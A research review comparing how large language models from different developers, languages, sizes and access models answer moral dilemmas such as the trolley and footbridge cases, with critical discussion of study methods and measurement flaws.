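- ETHICS is a much larger English collection, with separate parts for commonsense morality, deontology, justice, utilitarianism and virtue.
- CMoralEval contains scenarios and judgments that people wrote in Chinese, and the researchers used 6,072 questions from it in each language.
- UniMoral has scenarios and judgments from speakers of each language, and the researchers used 194 questions per language.

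The researchers machine-translated the first three collections and wrote the instructions in the same language as each question. They asked the models to think step by step, give a verdict and summarise their reason. The models' verdicts usually matched human verdicts most closely in English.

Farid and colleagues studied the reasons given by Qwen3.5 27B, the model with the best average results. They gave each of its explanations to a second model, Llama 3.3 70B, along with short definitions of ten moral theories. These included utilitarianism, deontology, virtue ethics, care ethics and rights-based ethics, as well as less likely candidates such as egoism and obedience to God's commands. Llama scored how strongly each theory had influenced each explanation.

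Utilitarianism received the largest share of assignments in five languages, between 0.38 and 0.56. In Hindi, deontology received the largest share, 0.38. Farid and colleagues conclude that the model's reasons are much more alike across languages than its verdicts.

The figures for the five languages are less alike than this suggests. The highest utilitarian share is nearly one and a half times the lowest, and a share of 0.38 means that most of the assignments went to other theories. The list of theories also makes it easier for utilitarianism to come first. It is the only theory on the list based on what is best for everyone, while reasons usually called deontological can fall under deontology, rights-based ethics or several others. The same explanations might look more evenly balanced under the two-sided scheme that Samway and colleagues used.

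Llama also checked each explanation for 15 stages of reasoning, such as identifying the problem, considering who is affected, weighing consequences and stating a decision. The overall pattern was similar in every language. Identifying the problem and applying an ethical theory were always among the most common stages. Consulting other people and planning how to carry out the decision each appeared in at most 6% of explanations.

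Emphasis differed somewhat between languages. In Arabic, 67% of Qwen's explanations considered who was affected, the highest share of any language. Qwen clearly stated a decision in 70% of its Spanish explanations and 68% of its English ones, but in only 47% of its Hindi ones. The Hindi explanations also put more emphasis on the earlier stages, which concern duties and principles, while the English and Spanish ones put more on weighing consequences. That fits the result about theories, but it is hardly independent evidence, because the same judge read the same explanations.

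### Is Hindi really different?

The difference in Hindi would matter a great deal if it were real, because users who asked for moral advice in Hindi would be more likely to get answers based on duties, and less likely to get answers based on outcomes, than users who asked in English. It would also be one of the few findings in this field that directly concern whether models lean consequentialist or deontological.

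However, the theory scores describe only one of the 13 models the study tested, Qwen3.5 27B, which may have some peculiarity in Hindi that Llama or Gemma models lack. Llama 3.3 70B, which did the scoring, may also score Hindi explanations in a peculiar way. Meta lists Hindi as a language that its Llama models support, but people checked the scores on only 40 explanations, and the scoring errors were larger in Hindi.

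Errors alone don't easily explain the result. If Llama had assigned theories at random in Hindi, the ten shares would have moved closer together, and there would be no particular reason to expect deontology to come first. The errors would have to favour deontology, for example if Llama treated Hindi words for "should" or "proper" as signs of duty even when the argument was about consequences. A check of 40 explanations is too small to rule this out.

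Qwen's Hindi explanations may also look more deontological because they are shorter. A short explanation is more likely to mention only a duty, since weighing consequences usually requires describing what would happen in each case. If Qwen cut its Hindi explanations short, they could look more deontological without any change in what it was disposed to choose. The low share of Hindi explanations that state a decision is consistent with Qwen having cut them short.

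Qwen also did poorly on some of the Hindi questions. On the utilitarian part of ETHICS, it scored 0.45 in Hindi (where 1 is perfect) and at least 0.89 in every other language, so it may often have failed to compare outcomes as these questions required. But its Hindi score on the deontology part was even lower, at 0.13. Poor performance could therefore have distorted both kinds of reasoning, and it does not by itself explain why deontology came out ahead.

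The first version of the paper offers some indirect support for a real difference. It covered German and Urdu instead of Arabic and Russian, and gave Urdu as its example of a language with deontological reasoning. Hindi and Urdu speakers can usually understand each other in everyday conversation, so a similar result in both languages is less likely to be a coincidence. The result could still come from a general weakness of the models in South Asian languages. Although Hindi and Urdu use different scripts, both have far less text online than English.

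A better test would use several models and ask Hindi speakers to classify the explanations without knowing which model wrote each one. These readers could also compare Hindi and English explanations of the same length for the same question. Until then, the deontological lean in Hindi is a plausible result from one model rather than an established effect of the language.

### Did the questions decide the theory?

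The similarity between the other five languages also has an explanation unrelated to the model's morals. Many of the prompts named a theory and told the model to use it. The Hindi prompt for the utilitarian questions described the model as an expert in utilitarian ethics and asked which option was better for overall welfare. The Chinese prompt for the deontology questions explained that deontology is about duties and rules, and the Spanish prompt for the virtue questions asked the model to apply virtue ethics.

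A model that follows such instructions will give utilitarian reasons for the utilitarian questions in any language. If each language has the same mix of questions, the mix of theories should be similar across languages too. About 20,000 of the roughly 26,400 English questions come from ETHICS, so its five parts could easily dominate the totals. All of those parts except commonsense and justice ask for one of the ten theories by name.

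The wording of the questions clearly affects at least the vocabulary of the answers. When the researchers compared the writing of another model, OLMo 2, with its training text, the matching passages contained many names of moral theories for the parts of ETHICS that mention those theories, and almost none for the commonsense part. The instructions may also affect the stages of reasoning. Applying an ethical theory was one of the most common stages, and many of the prompts required it.

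The shared instructions could have produced the similarity between the five languages, which makes it less impressive. Qwen had the same instructions in Hindi, so they cannot explain why Hindi differed unless Qwen followed them less well in that language. Because the instructions could also have influenced the utilitarian share of 0.56, that figure does not measure how utilitarian Qwen is. Measuring that would require looking only at questions that leave the choice of theory open, such as those in UniMoral.

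### How similar reasons lead to different verdicts

The models' verdicts varied with the language. On the questions originally in English, verdicts differed 18% of the time between English and Spanish, one of the closest pairs, 20% between English and Russian, and 21% between English and Chinese. On the questions from CMoralEval, English and Chinese were the closest pair, but their verdicts still differed 18% of the time.

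One reason this can happen is that a moral theory doesn't settle a case without assumptions about the facts. In the Heinz dilemma, a utilitarian could say that Heinz should steal the drug because his wife's life is worth far more than the inventor's loss. Another could say that he shouldn't, because if people steal new drugs, fewer inventors will make them. Both arguments are utilitarian, and Llama would probably classify them the same way. If a model made the first argument in Spanish and the second in Russian, its verdict would change while its theory stayed the same.

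Adding up the theories across thousands of questions can also hide changes in individual answers. If a model gives utilitarian reasons for half of 100 questions in English and for the other half in Arabic, the utilitarian share is 50% in both languages, even though the type of reason changed on every question. The overall shares are therefore like a net shift. The closest equivalent to a flip rate would be the share of questions on which the main theory changes.

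The comparison between verdicts and reasons is also uneven, because the flip rates combine all 13 models, some of them very small, while the theory scores describe only Qwen3.5 27B, the model with the best results. That model may change its verdicts less often than the others. Comparing its reasons with its own flip rate would be fairer, since a weak model's erratic verdicts are little evidence of how a stronger model reasons.

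Individual cases can be messy. In an example from Farid and colleagues, someone who usually exercises with a trainer has stopped because the trainer is taking a break after overworking, and models are asked whether this is a reasonable explanation. One model said yes in English, Chinese, Spanish and Russian, said no in Arabic, and gave no usable verdict in Hindi.

In English and Chinese, the model cited overwork and the need for rest. In Russian, it said the break might show that the trainer was inefficient, an odd reason for the same verdict. Its Arabic reason was similar to the Russian one: the trainer could no longer train people effectively, so there was no point in continuing with her. That reason supports stopping, which the person had done, so it contradicts the model's Arabic verdict. This looks more like a misunderstanding of the question than a different moral view.

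## How do model families differ?

Models from different developers often agree about the most famous dilemmas. In English, most would divert a trolley to save five people, and most would refuse to push a man off a footbridge to save five. They disagree more about the reasons for a choice, unusual cases and whether to answer at all. Two models from the same company can differ as much as models from rival companies, so a family name such as GPT or Gemini is a poor guide to a model's moral leanings.

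### Which models would push the man off the footbridge?

In *Analyzing the Ethical Logic of Eight Large Language Models*, Neuman, Coleman and Shah (2025) gave both trolley cases to eight 2025 models, each from a different developer. They asked each model to analyse the case and pressed it for a decision if it did not make one.

| Model | Developer | Throw the lever? | Push the man? |
|---|---|---|---|
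| GPT-5 | OpenAI | Yes | No |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Anthropic | Yes | No |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google | Yes | Yes |
| Grok 4 | xAI | Yes | No |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Meta | Yes | No |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | DeepSeek | Yes | No |
| Sonar Reasoning Pro | Perplexity | Yes | No |
| Mistral Medium 3.1 | Mistral AI | No choice | No choice |

Six of the eight models treated the two cases differently. Claude objected that pushing the man would use him as an instrument, and Grok called it equivalent to murder. Gemini chose to push him because the numbers were the same in both cases. Mistral's model declined to make a personal decision.

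The six models that refused to push did not give deontological answers to every dilemma. All eight models, including Mistral's, answered that Heinz was justified in stealing the drug for his dying wife. In another dilemma, a lifeboat had room for only eight of nine people, and most of the models left behind either an artist or an elderly grandmother. GPT-5 left the grandmother behind on the grounds that she would be the least useful for survival. Many deontologists would rather draw lots than rank people by usefulness, even if they agreed with GPT-5 about the footbridge.

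Neuman and colleagues report one verdict per model rather than a percentage, so a model that would push the man off the footbridge 40% of the time could look the same as one that never would. They also point out that the models recognise these dilemmas immediately. A model may therefore repeat the textbook answer to the footbridge case but judge a similar, unfamiliar case differently.

### Refusing to harm one person while favouring aid to strangers

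Gemini's answer is surprising because an earlier model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, strongly disagreed with statements supporting instrumental harm, which means sacrificing people for a greater good. When Marraffini and colleagues tested models from 2023 and 2024, its average agreement with these statements was 1.53 out of 7, the lowest of any model with a usable score, compared with 3.31 for ordinary people. Google's models may have changed between generations, or agreeing with a general statement may differ from judging a particular case.

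Gemini 1.0 Pro also scored only 1.65 on instrumental harm, but it scored 5.82 on impartial beneficence, compared with 3.65 for ordinary people. Someone who saw only its impartial beneficence score would probably call it utilitarian.

This combination did not last in the Gemini family. Gemini 1.5 Pro rejected instrumental harm just as firmly, but it scored 3.15 for impartial beneficence, lower than ordinary people. Claude 3 Opus scored 3.13, and GPT-4 scored 3.64, almost the same as people. Marraffini and colleagues conclude that most models strongly endorse impartial beneficence, but some of the strongest models they tested did not.

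Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues (2025), in *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One*, used a finer scale for dilemmas in which someone must directly harm one person to help others. Six models each wrote a private argument and then rated the act from 1 (completely unacceptable) to 7 (completely acceptable), with 4 meaning neither. A model could therefore lean towards accepting the harm without fully endorsing it.

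The researchers describe GPT-4.1 as generally deontological but willing to override a rule when the gain is large. They describe QwQ, from the developer of Qwen, as consistently favouring the better outcome, whether or not this requires action or breaks a rule. These descriptions are limited evidence of how each model judges alone, because they are based partly on how ratings changed when copies of a model discussed a case together.

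### How much do a model's reasons reveal about its choices?

Samway and colleagues made the widest comparison, with 85 models by their own count. The models came from the GPT, Claude, Gemini, Llama, Qwen, DeepSeek and Mistral families, among others, and the newest date from spring 2025. In each scenario, the model chose which group of one to five people a self-driving car should save. The groups varied in age, gender, social status and fitness. Most models answered each scenario five times. One score measures the reasons a model gave, and a value above zero means those reasons were mostly consequentialist. A separate score for choices runs from 0 to 1, where 1 means always saving the larger group.

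Across all the models, the scores for reasons and choices were not strongly correlated. For example, Qwen 3 32B and DeepSeek V3 had almost the same score for their choices (0.95 and 0.94), but Qwen's reasons were fairly deontological (−0.23) and DeepSeek's were slightly consequentialist (0.09).

A low score for choices may reflect a model's unreliability more than its morals. A model that always picked option A, regardless of who was in it, would score about 0.5. Samway and colleagues found that models that kept their choice when the options changed places tended to save the larger group more often. Llama 3.1 8B scored only 0.58, and the simplest explanation is that its answers were erratic.

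The topic of a scenario affected the models' reasons about as much as the choice of model did. When models reasoned before deciding, their average score was 0.36 in scenarios about age and −0.14 in scenarios about gender. That difference of about 0.5 is as large as the gap between the most and least consequentialist of the 12 models in the comparison of reasoning and ordinary models. Models often discussed age in terms of the years of life at stake, but treated gender as a matter of fairness.

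Every model also gave more consequentialist reasons when the two groups differed in size. This is to be expected, since a model can only appeal to saving the most lives when one option saves more. The difference was larger in models that scored higher on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, but those models did not lean more towards either theory overall.

When the groups are the same size, a consequentialist reason can be very different from the usual argument for saving five people over one. In one example, a model saved five male doctors rather than five homeless people because the doctors would contribute more to society. The classification counts this reasoning as consequentialist, although many people who would divert the trolley would find it repugnant. A model family could therefore score high on consequentialism by ranking people's social value, without being more willing to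 sacrifice one person for five.

Models give more consequentialist reasons after a choice than before it, which can also skew comparisons between model families. If one developer's model explained its choices afterwards and another's reasoned before choosing, the first could look more consequentialist even if the two models were identical.

Reasons written before the choice also better predicted which models would save the larger group. Samway and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that models which decide first rely on associations with words such as "doctor" and then construct a justification based on outcomes. Their two prompts also differed in wording as well as order. When asked to choose first, models still reasoned first if they saw the heading "Scratchpad", so the researchers changed it to "Reasoning" in that prompt.

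### Fourteen models and 27 trolley problems

*Pull or Not to Pull?* (Ding, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 models from six developers on Absurd Trolley Problems, a set of 27 scenarios on which the public has cast over 100 million votes. The models, all from 2024 and 2025, included GPT-4o, o3, Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek R1 and Grok-3. The researchers told each model that it was an ethics expert and had to answer without evasion, and they turned off safety filters where they could.

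When the prompt included no ethical theory, every model diverted the trolley from five people towards one, and from five people towards four. Among the public, 73% did the same in the first case and 68% in the second. Every model also chose to sacrifice itself to save five people, which only 38% of voters would do, but a language model has no life to lose by making that choice.

Claude Opus 4 pulled the lever in 20 of the 27 scenarios, and Claude Sonnet 4, with reasoning turned on, did so in 16. All the other models fell between 15 and 20, so these two Anthropic models differed nearly as much as any two models in the study.

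But pulling the lever isn't always the consequentialist choice. In one scenario, it diverts the trolley from a good citizen to a criminal, so one person dies either way. Most voters (82%) pulled it, but the only models that did were o4-mini, DeepSeek V3, Grok-3 and Qwen 3 without reasoning. The voters may have thought the criminal deserved to die, which is not a reason based on outcomes.

Telling a model which ethical theory to follow had a larger effect than switching to another developer's model. On average, the models pulled the lever 66% of the time without a theory, 82% when told to follow utilitarianism and 31% when told to be loyal to family. Telling them to follow deontology made little difference (63%).

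The models may have been bad at following the deontological instruction. Their explanations contradicted their answers 14% of the time under deontology, compared with 5% under utilitarianism. Ding and colleagues report that models often cited a rule against harming innocent people but then chose the better outcome.

Some of the other results are hard to trust because the scenarios are worded unclearly. One describes a trolley heading for five sentient robots but does not explain what pulling the lever would do. In another, pulling the lever saves the player's best friend, but the number of strangers who die instead is one in the list of scenarios and five in the discussion of the results. Each model's totals include answers to these questions, so small differences between developers could easily be meaningless.

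### Are reasoning models more utilitarian?

In 2025, Pfeffer, Krügel and Uhl reported that OpenAI's o1-mini, a reasoning model trained to work through problems at length before answering, was more utilitarian than GPT-4o, which is not a reasoning model, on both the trolley and the footbridge dilemmas. They asked whether making models better at logic also makes them more susceptible to utilitarian arithmetic.

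Samway and colleagues found some support for this idea when they compared six reasoning models with the most similar ordinary models. The first figure in each cell is for the ordinary model and the second is for the reasoning model.

| Ordinary model and reasoning model | Score for reasons | Score for choices |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 32B and QwQ 32B | −0.09, 0.18 | 0.77, 0.93 |
| Qwen 3 30B, reasoning off and on | −0.04, 0.13 | 0.92, 0.94 |
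| Qwen 3 32B, reasoning off and on | −0.23, −0.01 | 0.95, 1.00 |
| Llama 3.1 8B and R1 Llama 8B | −0.08, 0.26 | 0.58, 0.87 |
| Llama 3.1 70B and R1 Llama 70B | −0.12, −0.09 | 0.74, 0.99 |
| DeepSeek V3 and DeepSeek R1 | 0.09, 0.05 | 0.94, 0.96 |

All six reasoning models saved the larger group more often than their non-reasoning counterparts, and five of them gave more consequentialist reasons. The two Qwen 3 comparisons are the best controlled because each uses the same model with reasoning off and on. With reasoning on, the score for reasons rose by about 0.2, but the choices barely changed because the model already saved the larger group nearly every time.

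Six pairs is a small sample, and both average differences were barely statistically significant. Self-driving-car scenarios also can't show whether reasoning models are more willing to use a person as a means to an end.

Johannes Himmelreich repeated Pfeffer and colleagues' test in March 2026 for *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?*. He used two non-reasoning models from 2024, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, and two reasoning models from 2025, o3-mini and o3. The original prompt mentioned the trolley problem by name, asked "Should I pull the lever?" and required a yes or no. GPT-4o answered yes 30% of the time, compared with 41.5% in the original test. GPT-4o-mini answered yes 99% of the time, so a lack of reasoning can't explain GPT-4o's low rate.

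In a second round of tests with the same prompt, 69% of GPT-4o's replies were refusals or gave no clear answer, so it did not usually answer no, either. Its yes answers rose to nearly 100% with two wordings, one that asked whether pulling the lever was morally permissible and one that described the scenario in full. With these wordings, all four models endorsed pulling the lever at least 94% of the time.

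Himmelreich attributes the refusals to the words "Should I", which make the question a request for advice. That is probably only part of the explanation. The version that described the scenario instead of naming the trolley problem apparently kept "Should I", and GPT-4o still answered yes every time, so a request for advice wasn't enough by itself to cause a refusal. Asking what is permissible also changes the moral question, since someone can think it permissible to pull the lever without thinking that one should.

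The footbridge results fit the original claim better. When the prompt described the case in full, the reasoning models o3-mini and o3 endorsed pushing the man 71% and 43% of the time, while the two ordinary models never did. The original wording hid most of this difference because o3-mini refused to answer 86% of the time and o3 55% of the time. When they did answer, they said no far more often than yes.

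GPT-4o-mini is an exception, calling it morally permissible to push the man off the footbridge 92% of the time, more often than either reasoning model. However, Himmelreich also found that it answered yes to the trolley problem even when he reversed the meanings of yes and no, so its footbridge answers may reflect a tendency to say yes more than any moral view.

Results from other developers' models also count against a general link between reasoning and utilitarian answers. The reasoning models Grok 4 and Sonar Reasoning Pro both refused to push the man when Neuman and colleagues asked them. GPT-5, a later OpenAI model than o3, also refused. The evidence supports the narrower claim that two OpenAI reasoning models from early 2025 were more willing than GPT-4o to push him, at least when the prompt described the scenario.

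GPT-4o's rate of yes answers to the original trolley question fell from 30% to 14% in nine days, although the prompt and the listed version of the model stayed the same. A 16-point gap between two families is therefore weak evidence of a lasting difference, especially if the researchers tested each model only once. The 71-point gap between o3-mini and GPT-4o on the footbridge question is much stronger evidence.

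### What causes the differences?

The most direct evidence concerns preference training. Developers usually train a model to imitate good answers first, then show it pairs of answers and train it to favour the one that people, or another model, preferred. Samway and colleagues compared four open-weight models before and after direct preference optimisation, a common form of this second step.

Three of the four models gave more deontological reasons after the training. OLMo 2 32B went from 0.26 to 0.15, OLMo 2 13B from 0.04 to −0.10, and Tülu 3 70B from −0.07 to −0.12. The smallest model, Instella 3B, moved the other way, from 0.26 to 0.33. All four also saved the larger group more often.

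Each comparison follows one model through one stage of training, so it is much better evidence of a cause than a comparison between GPT and Claude. But the changes in reasons were small, and the experiment does not show which preferred answers produced them. Some of the improvement in choices may just be greater reliability, since Instella's score for choices rose from 0.50, the score expected from guessing, to 0.62.

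Samway and colleagues also found that smaller models tended to give more consequentialist reasons than larger models in the same family. They suggest this is because smaller models usually receive less safety training, but this is a guess. Their own experiment gives it only mixed support, since preference training made the smallest model's reasons more consequentialist.

GPT-4o's answers show that refusals affect how utilitarian a model appears. The cause of the refusals is less certain. Himmelreich thinks OpenAI may have changed a safety filter separate from the model, which would explain how the answers shifted in nine days. He could not check this because he had not recorded the code that OpenAI supplies to identify the system behind each reply. Outside researchers can change a prompt's wording and count the refusals, but they cannot turn OpenAI's policy on and off to test its effect.

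Studies also differ in how they handle refusals, which can create apparent differences between families. Samway and colleagues asked each question up to ten times until the model gave a valid answer. Ding and colleagues tried to prevent refusals, while Neuman and colleagues recorded Mistral's refusals as a separate result. A cautious model could look undecided in one of these studies and strongly utilitarian in another.

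Developers' published rules for how their models should behave are another possible cause. Anthropic, for example, trains Claude partly on a written set of principles, a method it calls Constitutional AI. But GPT-5, Llama 4 and DeepSeek V3.1, whose developers do not train them on Anthropic's principles, also refused to push the man off the footbridge, so those principles may not be the reason Claude refused. Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 disagreed about many of the 27 trolley problems, even though they come from the same developer and the same generation.

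Ding and colleagues attribute a moral outlook to each company. In their view, OpenAI favours intervention, while Google and Alibaba are more conservative, possibly because they want decisions that are easy to defend legally. They infer these motives from the models' answers, so the answers are not independent evidence of the motives. Neuman and colleagues think the models' caution and concern about harm probably come from the later stages of training, but acknowledge that they cannot separate the effects of those stages from those of the original training text in commercial models.

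A proper test would train two copies of one model identically except for one written rule, such as a ban on using people as a means, and give both the switch and footbridge versions of the trolley problem. Only OpenAI or Anthropic could do this with the full training process behind GPT or Claude. Other researchers could try it with OLMo 2, because its developer has released versions from before and after preference training.

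## Do open and closed models differ?

Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model, the numbers set by its training. A closed model is available only through a service its developer controls. In Moral Machine tests, closed models have usually made choices closer to people's than open ones, but open models with more than 10 billion parameters come about as close. There is no good evidence that openness itself makes a model more or less consequentialist. Most of the research comes from a series of studies by Kazuhiro Takemoto and colleagues, which mainly measure how closely models' choices match people's rather than which way the models lean morally.

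### The first four models

*The Moral Machine Experiment on Large Language Models* (Takemoto, 2023) tested three closed models (GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Google's PaLM 2) and one open model, the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. Each scenario described two possible outcomes of a brake failure, and the prompt asked which was better for autonomous driving. GPT-4 received 10,000 scenarios because of the cost, and the others received 50,000 each.

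Takemoto calculated an AMCE for each of the nine features in the original Moral Machine, then measured how far each model's nine values were from the human ones:

D = √[(m₁ − h₁)² + (m₂ − h₂)² + … + (m₉ − h₉)²]

Here m is the model's AMCE for a feature and h is the human one. If a model differed from people by 0.3 on age and 0.4 on the number of lives, and matched them on everything else, its distance would be √(0.09 + 0.16) = 0.5. MultiTP's misalignment scores use six percentages instead of nine AMCEs, so they aren't comparable with these distances.

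GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were the closest to people. PaLM 2, also a closed model, was the furthest away. It slightly preferred to save fewer people, while the other three models preferred to save more. But when Takemoto asked PaLM 2 why it had saved a smaller group, it often answered that this would result in fewer deaths. It seems to have got the numbers wrong, but its reason was consequentialist.

### Closeness to people across 52 models

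*Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models* (Ahmad and Takemoto, 2025) extended the test to 52 models, including versions of GPT, Claude, Gemini, Llama and Gemma. The median distance from people was 0.9 for closed models and 1.2 for open ones, a statistically significant difference. However, the median was also 0.9 for open models with more than 10 billion parameters. Larger open models tended to be closer to people (a correlation of −0.54).

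These distances are large. A model that chose at random would have AMCEs of about zero, which puts it at a distance of about 1.1 or 1.2 using the paper's rounded human values. The median open model was therefore no closer to people than a model choosing at random would be.

A short distance isn't a sign of consequentialism either. A model that always saved the larger group, always saved humans over pets and ignored everything else would have a distance of about 0.9, the same as the median closed model's, because people also care about age, social status and whether pedestrians are obeying the law. Its distance would shrink only if it favoured the young or the rich, or saved the larger group less reliably.

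The AMCE for the number of lives is more relevant to a model's lean. Ahmad and Takemoto report these values, some of them as ranges:

| Respondents | Access | AMCE for saving more lives |
|---|---|---|
| People | | 0.6 to 0.7 |
| o1-mini | Closed | About 1.0 |
| GPT-4 | Closed | Above 0.9 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Closed | Above 0.8 |
| Most GPT-4o models | Closed | About 0.7 |
| Gemini 1.0 and 1.5 | Closed | 0.4 to 0.8 |
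| PaLM 2 | Closed | −0.3 |
| Most Llama models | Open | 0.2 to 0.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Open | −0.3 |
| Gemma 2 2B and 9B | Open | −0.4 |

Open and closed models overlap a lot, and both kinds include models that seemed to prefer saving fewer people. GPT-4 favoured saving the larger number of people more strongly than humans did, which increased its distance from them. A model with a value of 0.35 on this feature would be about as far from humans as one with 0.95, although the two models' preferences are very different.

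Updates to closed models did not consistently bring their preferences closer to people's. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was closer than Claude 3 Sonnet, but Claude 3.5 Haiku was further than Claude 3 Haiku. In March 2023, GPT-3.5 strongly favoured pedestrians who were obeying the law (an AMCE of 0.7), but later versions had almost no such preference. GPT-4 hardly changed between March 2023 and January 2024.

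### What does a tenfold increase in size predict?

Takemoto (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models*, tested 75 configurations with between 0.27 billion and 1,000 billion parameters. Some were the same model with its reasoning mode on or off. The fitted relation between distance (D) and number of parameters (S) was

D ∝ S^(−0.10).

The predicted distance falls by about 21% when a model is ten times larger (10^(−0.10) ≈ 0.79). Halving the distance would take a model about 1,000 times larger (2^(1/0.10) = 1,024). Size explained half of the variation in distance (R² = 0.50), so individual models can be far from their predicted distances.

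When the calculation allows for differences between model families, it predicts a distance of about 1.4 for a model with 1 billion parameters, 1.1 for 10 billion, 0.9 for 100 billion and 0.7 for 1,000 billion. A typical model with fewer than 10 billion parameters is therefore no closer to people than random choices would be. This helps explain why the gap between open and closed models disappeared when Ahmad and Takemoto looked only at larger open models.

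Reasoning models were closer to people, especially when they were small. The fitted coefficients imply that reasoning reduces the distance by about 30% for a model with 1 billion parameters, 20% for 10 billion and 9% for 100 billion. By about 500 billion, the predicted reduction is zero. After accounting for size and reasoning, a model's family made little difference, typically about 4%. However, this estimate is based on only five family groups, which is too few to measure the effect well, and one of them, "Other", combined GPT, Claude and Mistral.

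These results don't show that larger models are more consequentialist. Takemoto's paper analyses only the combined distance and leaves the separate AMCEs for each model in an online repository. The distance could fall because larger models put more weight on saving lives, or because their preferences about age and social status are more human-like.

### Are small models just answering badly?

Part of the improvement with size probably comes from larger models handling the test better. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found a flaw in the scenarios that Takemoto's original code generated. When the groups differed in number, the larger one was linked to the same label about three-quarters of the time. A model that always picked one label, regardless of the numbers, would therefore have an AMCE of about 0.5 or −0.5 for saving more lives, depending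 on the label.

Passengers always had one label and pedestrians the other. This casts doubt on one of the largest changes that Ahmad and Takemoto report, Gemini 1.5 Flash's shift from strongly favouring passengers (−0.7) to strongly favouring pedestrians (0.7) after an update. The update may have changed only which label the model tended to choose. The two later studies generated scenarios the same way, so they may share the flaw.

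Oh and Demberg balanced the scenarios and tried small changes to the prompt, such as replacing "Case 1" and "Case 2" with "(A)" and "(B)". In scenarios where only the number of lives differed, Llama 3 8B changed its answer 45% of the time on average, and Llama 3.1 70B did so 22% of the time. Nearly half of the larger model's changes came from one format that listed the second label first.

When asked to choose between killing people and killing nobody, with "(A)" and "(B)" as the labels, Llama 2 7B chose to kill nobody only 51% of the time, about the same as guessing, while Llama 3.1 70B did so 94% of the time. The difference between a small model's choices and people's may therefore be very weak evidence about its morals.

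### Larger models on other moral tests

Marraffini and colleagues measured moral leanings more directly by giving the Oxford Utilitarianism Scale to both open and closed models. The six closed models averaged 2.2 out of 7 for instrumental harm, compared with 2.7 for the five open models that gave usable answers. So the closed models were slightly more opposed to sacrificing people for a greater good.

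Size could explain this difference too. The two larger open models, Llama 3 70B and Mixtral 8x7B, scored 2.0 and 2.1, well within the range of the closed ones. The smaller Mistral 7B scored 3.2, close to the 3.3 of ordinary people. It also supported impartial beneficence much more than Mixtral did (5.6 compared with 4.2). Mistral 7B and Mixtral come from the same developer, and the larger model was less utilitarian in both respects, but one pair is not enough to establish a trend.

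Larger models become more like people on some moral tests but not others. Kirgis (2025), in *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, asked models to rate how wrong the conduct was in 116 short scenarios, such as a girl taking the car after her father told her not to. Larger and more capable models were usually further from the average American's ratings. They put less weight on loyalty and authority, and more on care, fairness and liberty.

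Open models from Meta and DeepSeek were among the closest to people in that study, but so was xAI's Grok-3, which was closed at the time. The result doesn't contradict Takemoto's, because a model's choices about whom to save from a car can become more like people's while its judgments of disobedience become less like theirs. Kirgis describes the findings as preliminary, and the study didn't measure how consequentialist the models were.

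### Does openness itself matter?

An early study, *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs* (Scherrer, Shi and colleagues, 2023), found a divide between open and closed models. It tested 28 models on 680 scenarios with no obvious answer, such as whether to help a terminally ill mother end her life. Closed models tended to agree with each other, especially GPT-4, PaLM 2 and two versions of Claude. But these models could have agreed because their developers trained them in similar ways.

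Publishing a model's parameters does not change its answers, so any difference between open and closed models must come from something else that tends to go with openness.

Size is the most obvious possible explanation for differences between open and closed models. Many open models are small enough to run on a laptop, while closed services seldom use models that small. The same pattern appears in tests of accuracy. In *MM-MoralBench* (2024), which tests models on moral questions with images, closed models did better overall, but the best large open models came close.

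Adjusting for size is difficult because OpenAI and Anthropic do not publish parameter counts for GPT and Claude. Takemoto used estimates from a paper about finding errors in clinical notes. If an estimate is ten times too high, the predicted distance will be about 21% too low, and the closed model will look worse for its size than it is. Errors in the estimates cannot explain the whole relation between size and distance, because it also appears within Llama, Gemma, Qwen and DeepSeek, whose sizes are public.

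Release dates can also skew the comparison, since a difference between an open model from 2023 and a closed one from 2025 partly reflects two years of progress in training. Takemoto found no effect of release date after accounting for size, but 95% of the models came out in 2024 or 2025, so the study was unlikely to detect a slow change.

Another problem is that these studies exclude refusals. In the 2023 study, GPT-4 gave a valid answer 95% of the time and Llama 2 7B 80%. The larger Llama 2 13B almost never gave one, so Takemoto left it out, which makes the open models look more willing to choose who dies than they were. *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?* shows that refusals also skewed results for a closed model, making GPT-4o seem less utilitarian.

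A closed service may also insert hidden instructions, called a system prompt, before the user's message, or pass the model's answer through a separate filter. Researchers who send the same question to GPT and Llama can't be sure that both models receive the same text.

To isolate the effect of a closed service, researchers could give one model the same dilemmas twice, once by running its published parameters on their own computers and once through the developer's service. Any difference beyond normal random variation would come from the service. To test whether developers train open models differently, researchers would need an open and a closed model from the same company, with the same size, release date and original training text. Google could do this with Gemma and Gemini, but outsiders do not know Gemini's size.

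An easier test could use existing data. Takemoto's repository lists each model's AMCEs, size, release date, reasoning mode and rate of valid answers, and whether it is open. Researchers could compare open and closed models of similar size to see whether they differ in how strongly they prefer to save more lives. The 2026 paper's calculations did not include openness. This test would still depend on estimated sizes for the closed models and on scenarios that may favour one label.

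### What can researchers check with open weights?

With an open model, researchers can see the complete prompt, keep a copy of the exact version they tested, and read the probability the model assigns to each answer. A model that gives "Case 1" a probability of 51% and one that gives it 99% may both answer "Case 1", but only the second has a strong preference.

Only some closed services provide these probabilities. Kirgis could get them from xAI and from OpenAI's non-reasoning models, but had to ask every other model each question ten times and average the answers. Scherrer and colleagues also had to estimate GPT-4's and Claude's preferences from repeated answers.

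Open weights also let researchers change a model and observe the effect. *MoralReason* (2025) started with Qwen3-4B-Base, a small model not yet trained to follow instructions. The model's answers fitted virtue ethics best (a score of 0.59), while utilitarianism and deontology each scored 0.21. The researchers then trained separate utilitarian and deontological versions using reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for the desired answers. Both shifted clearly towards the intended theory, and the deontological version's score for deontology rose to about 0.66. The method did not work for virtue ethics.

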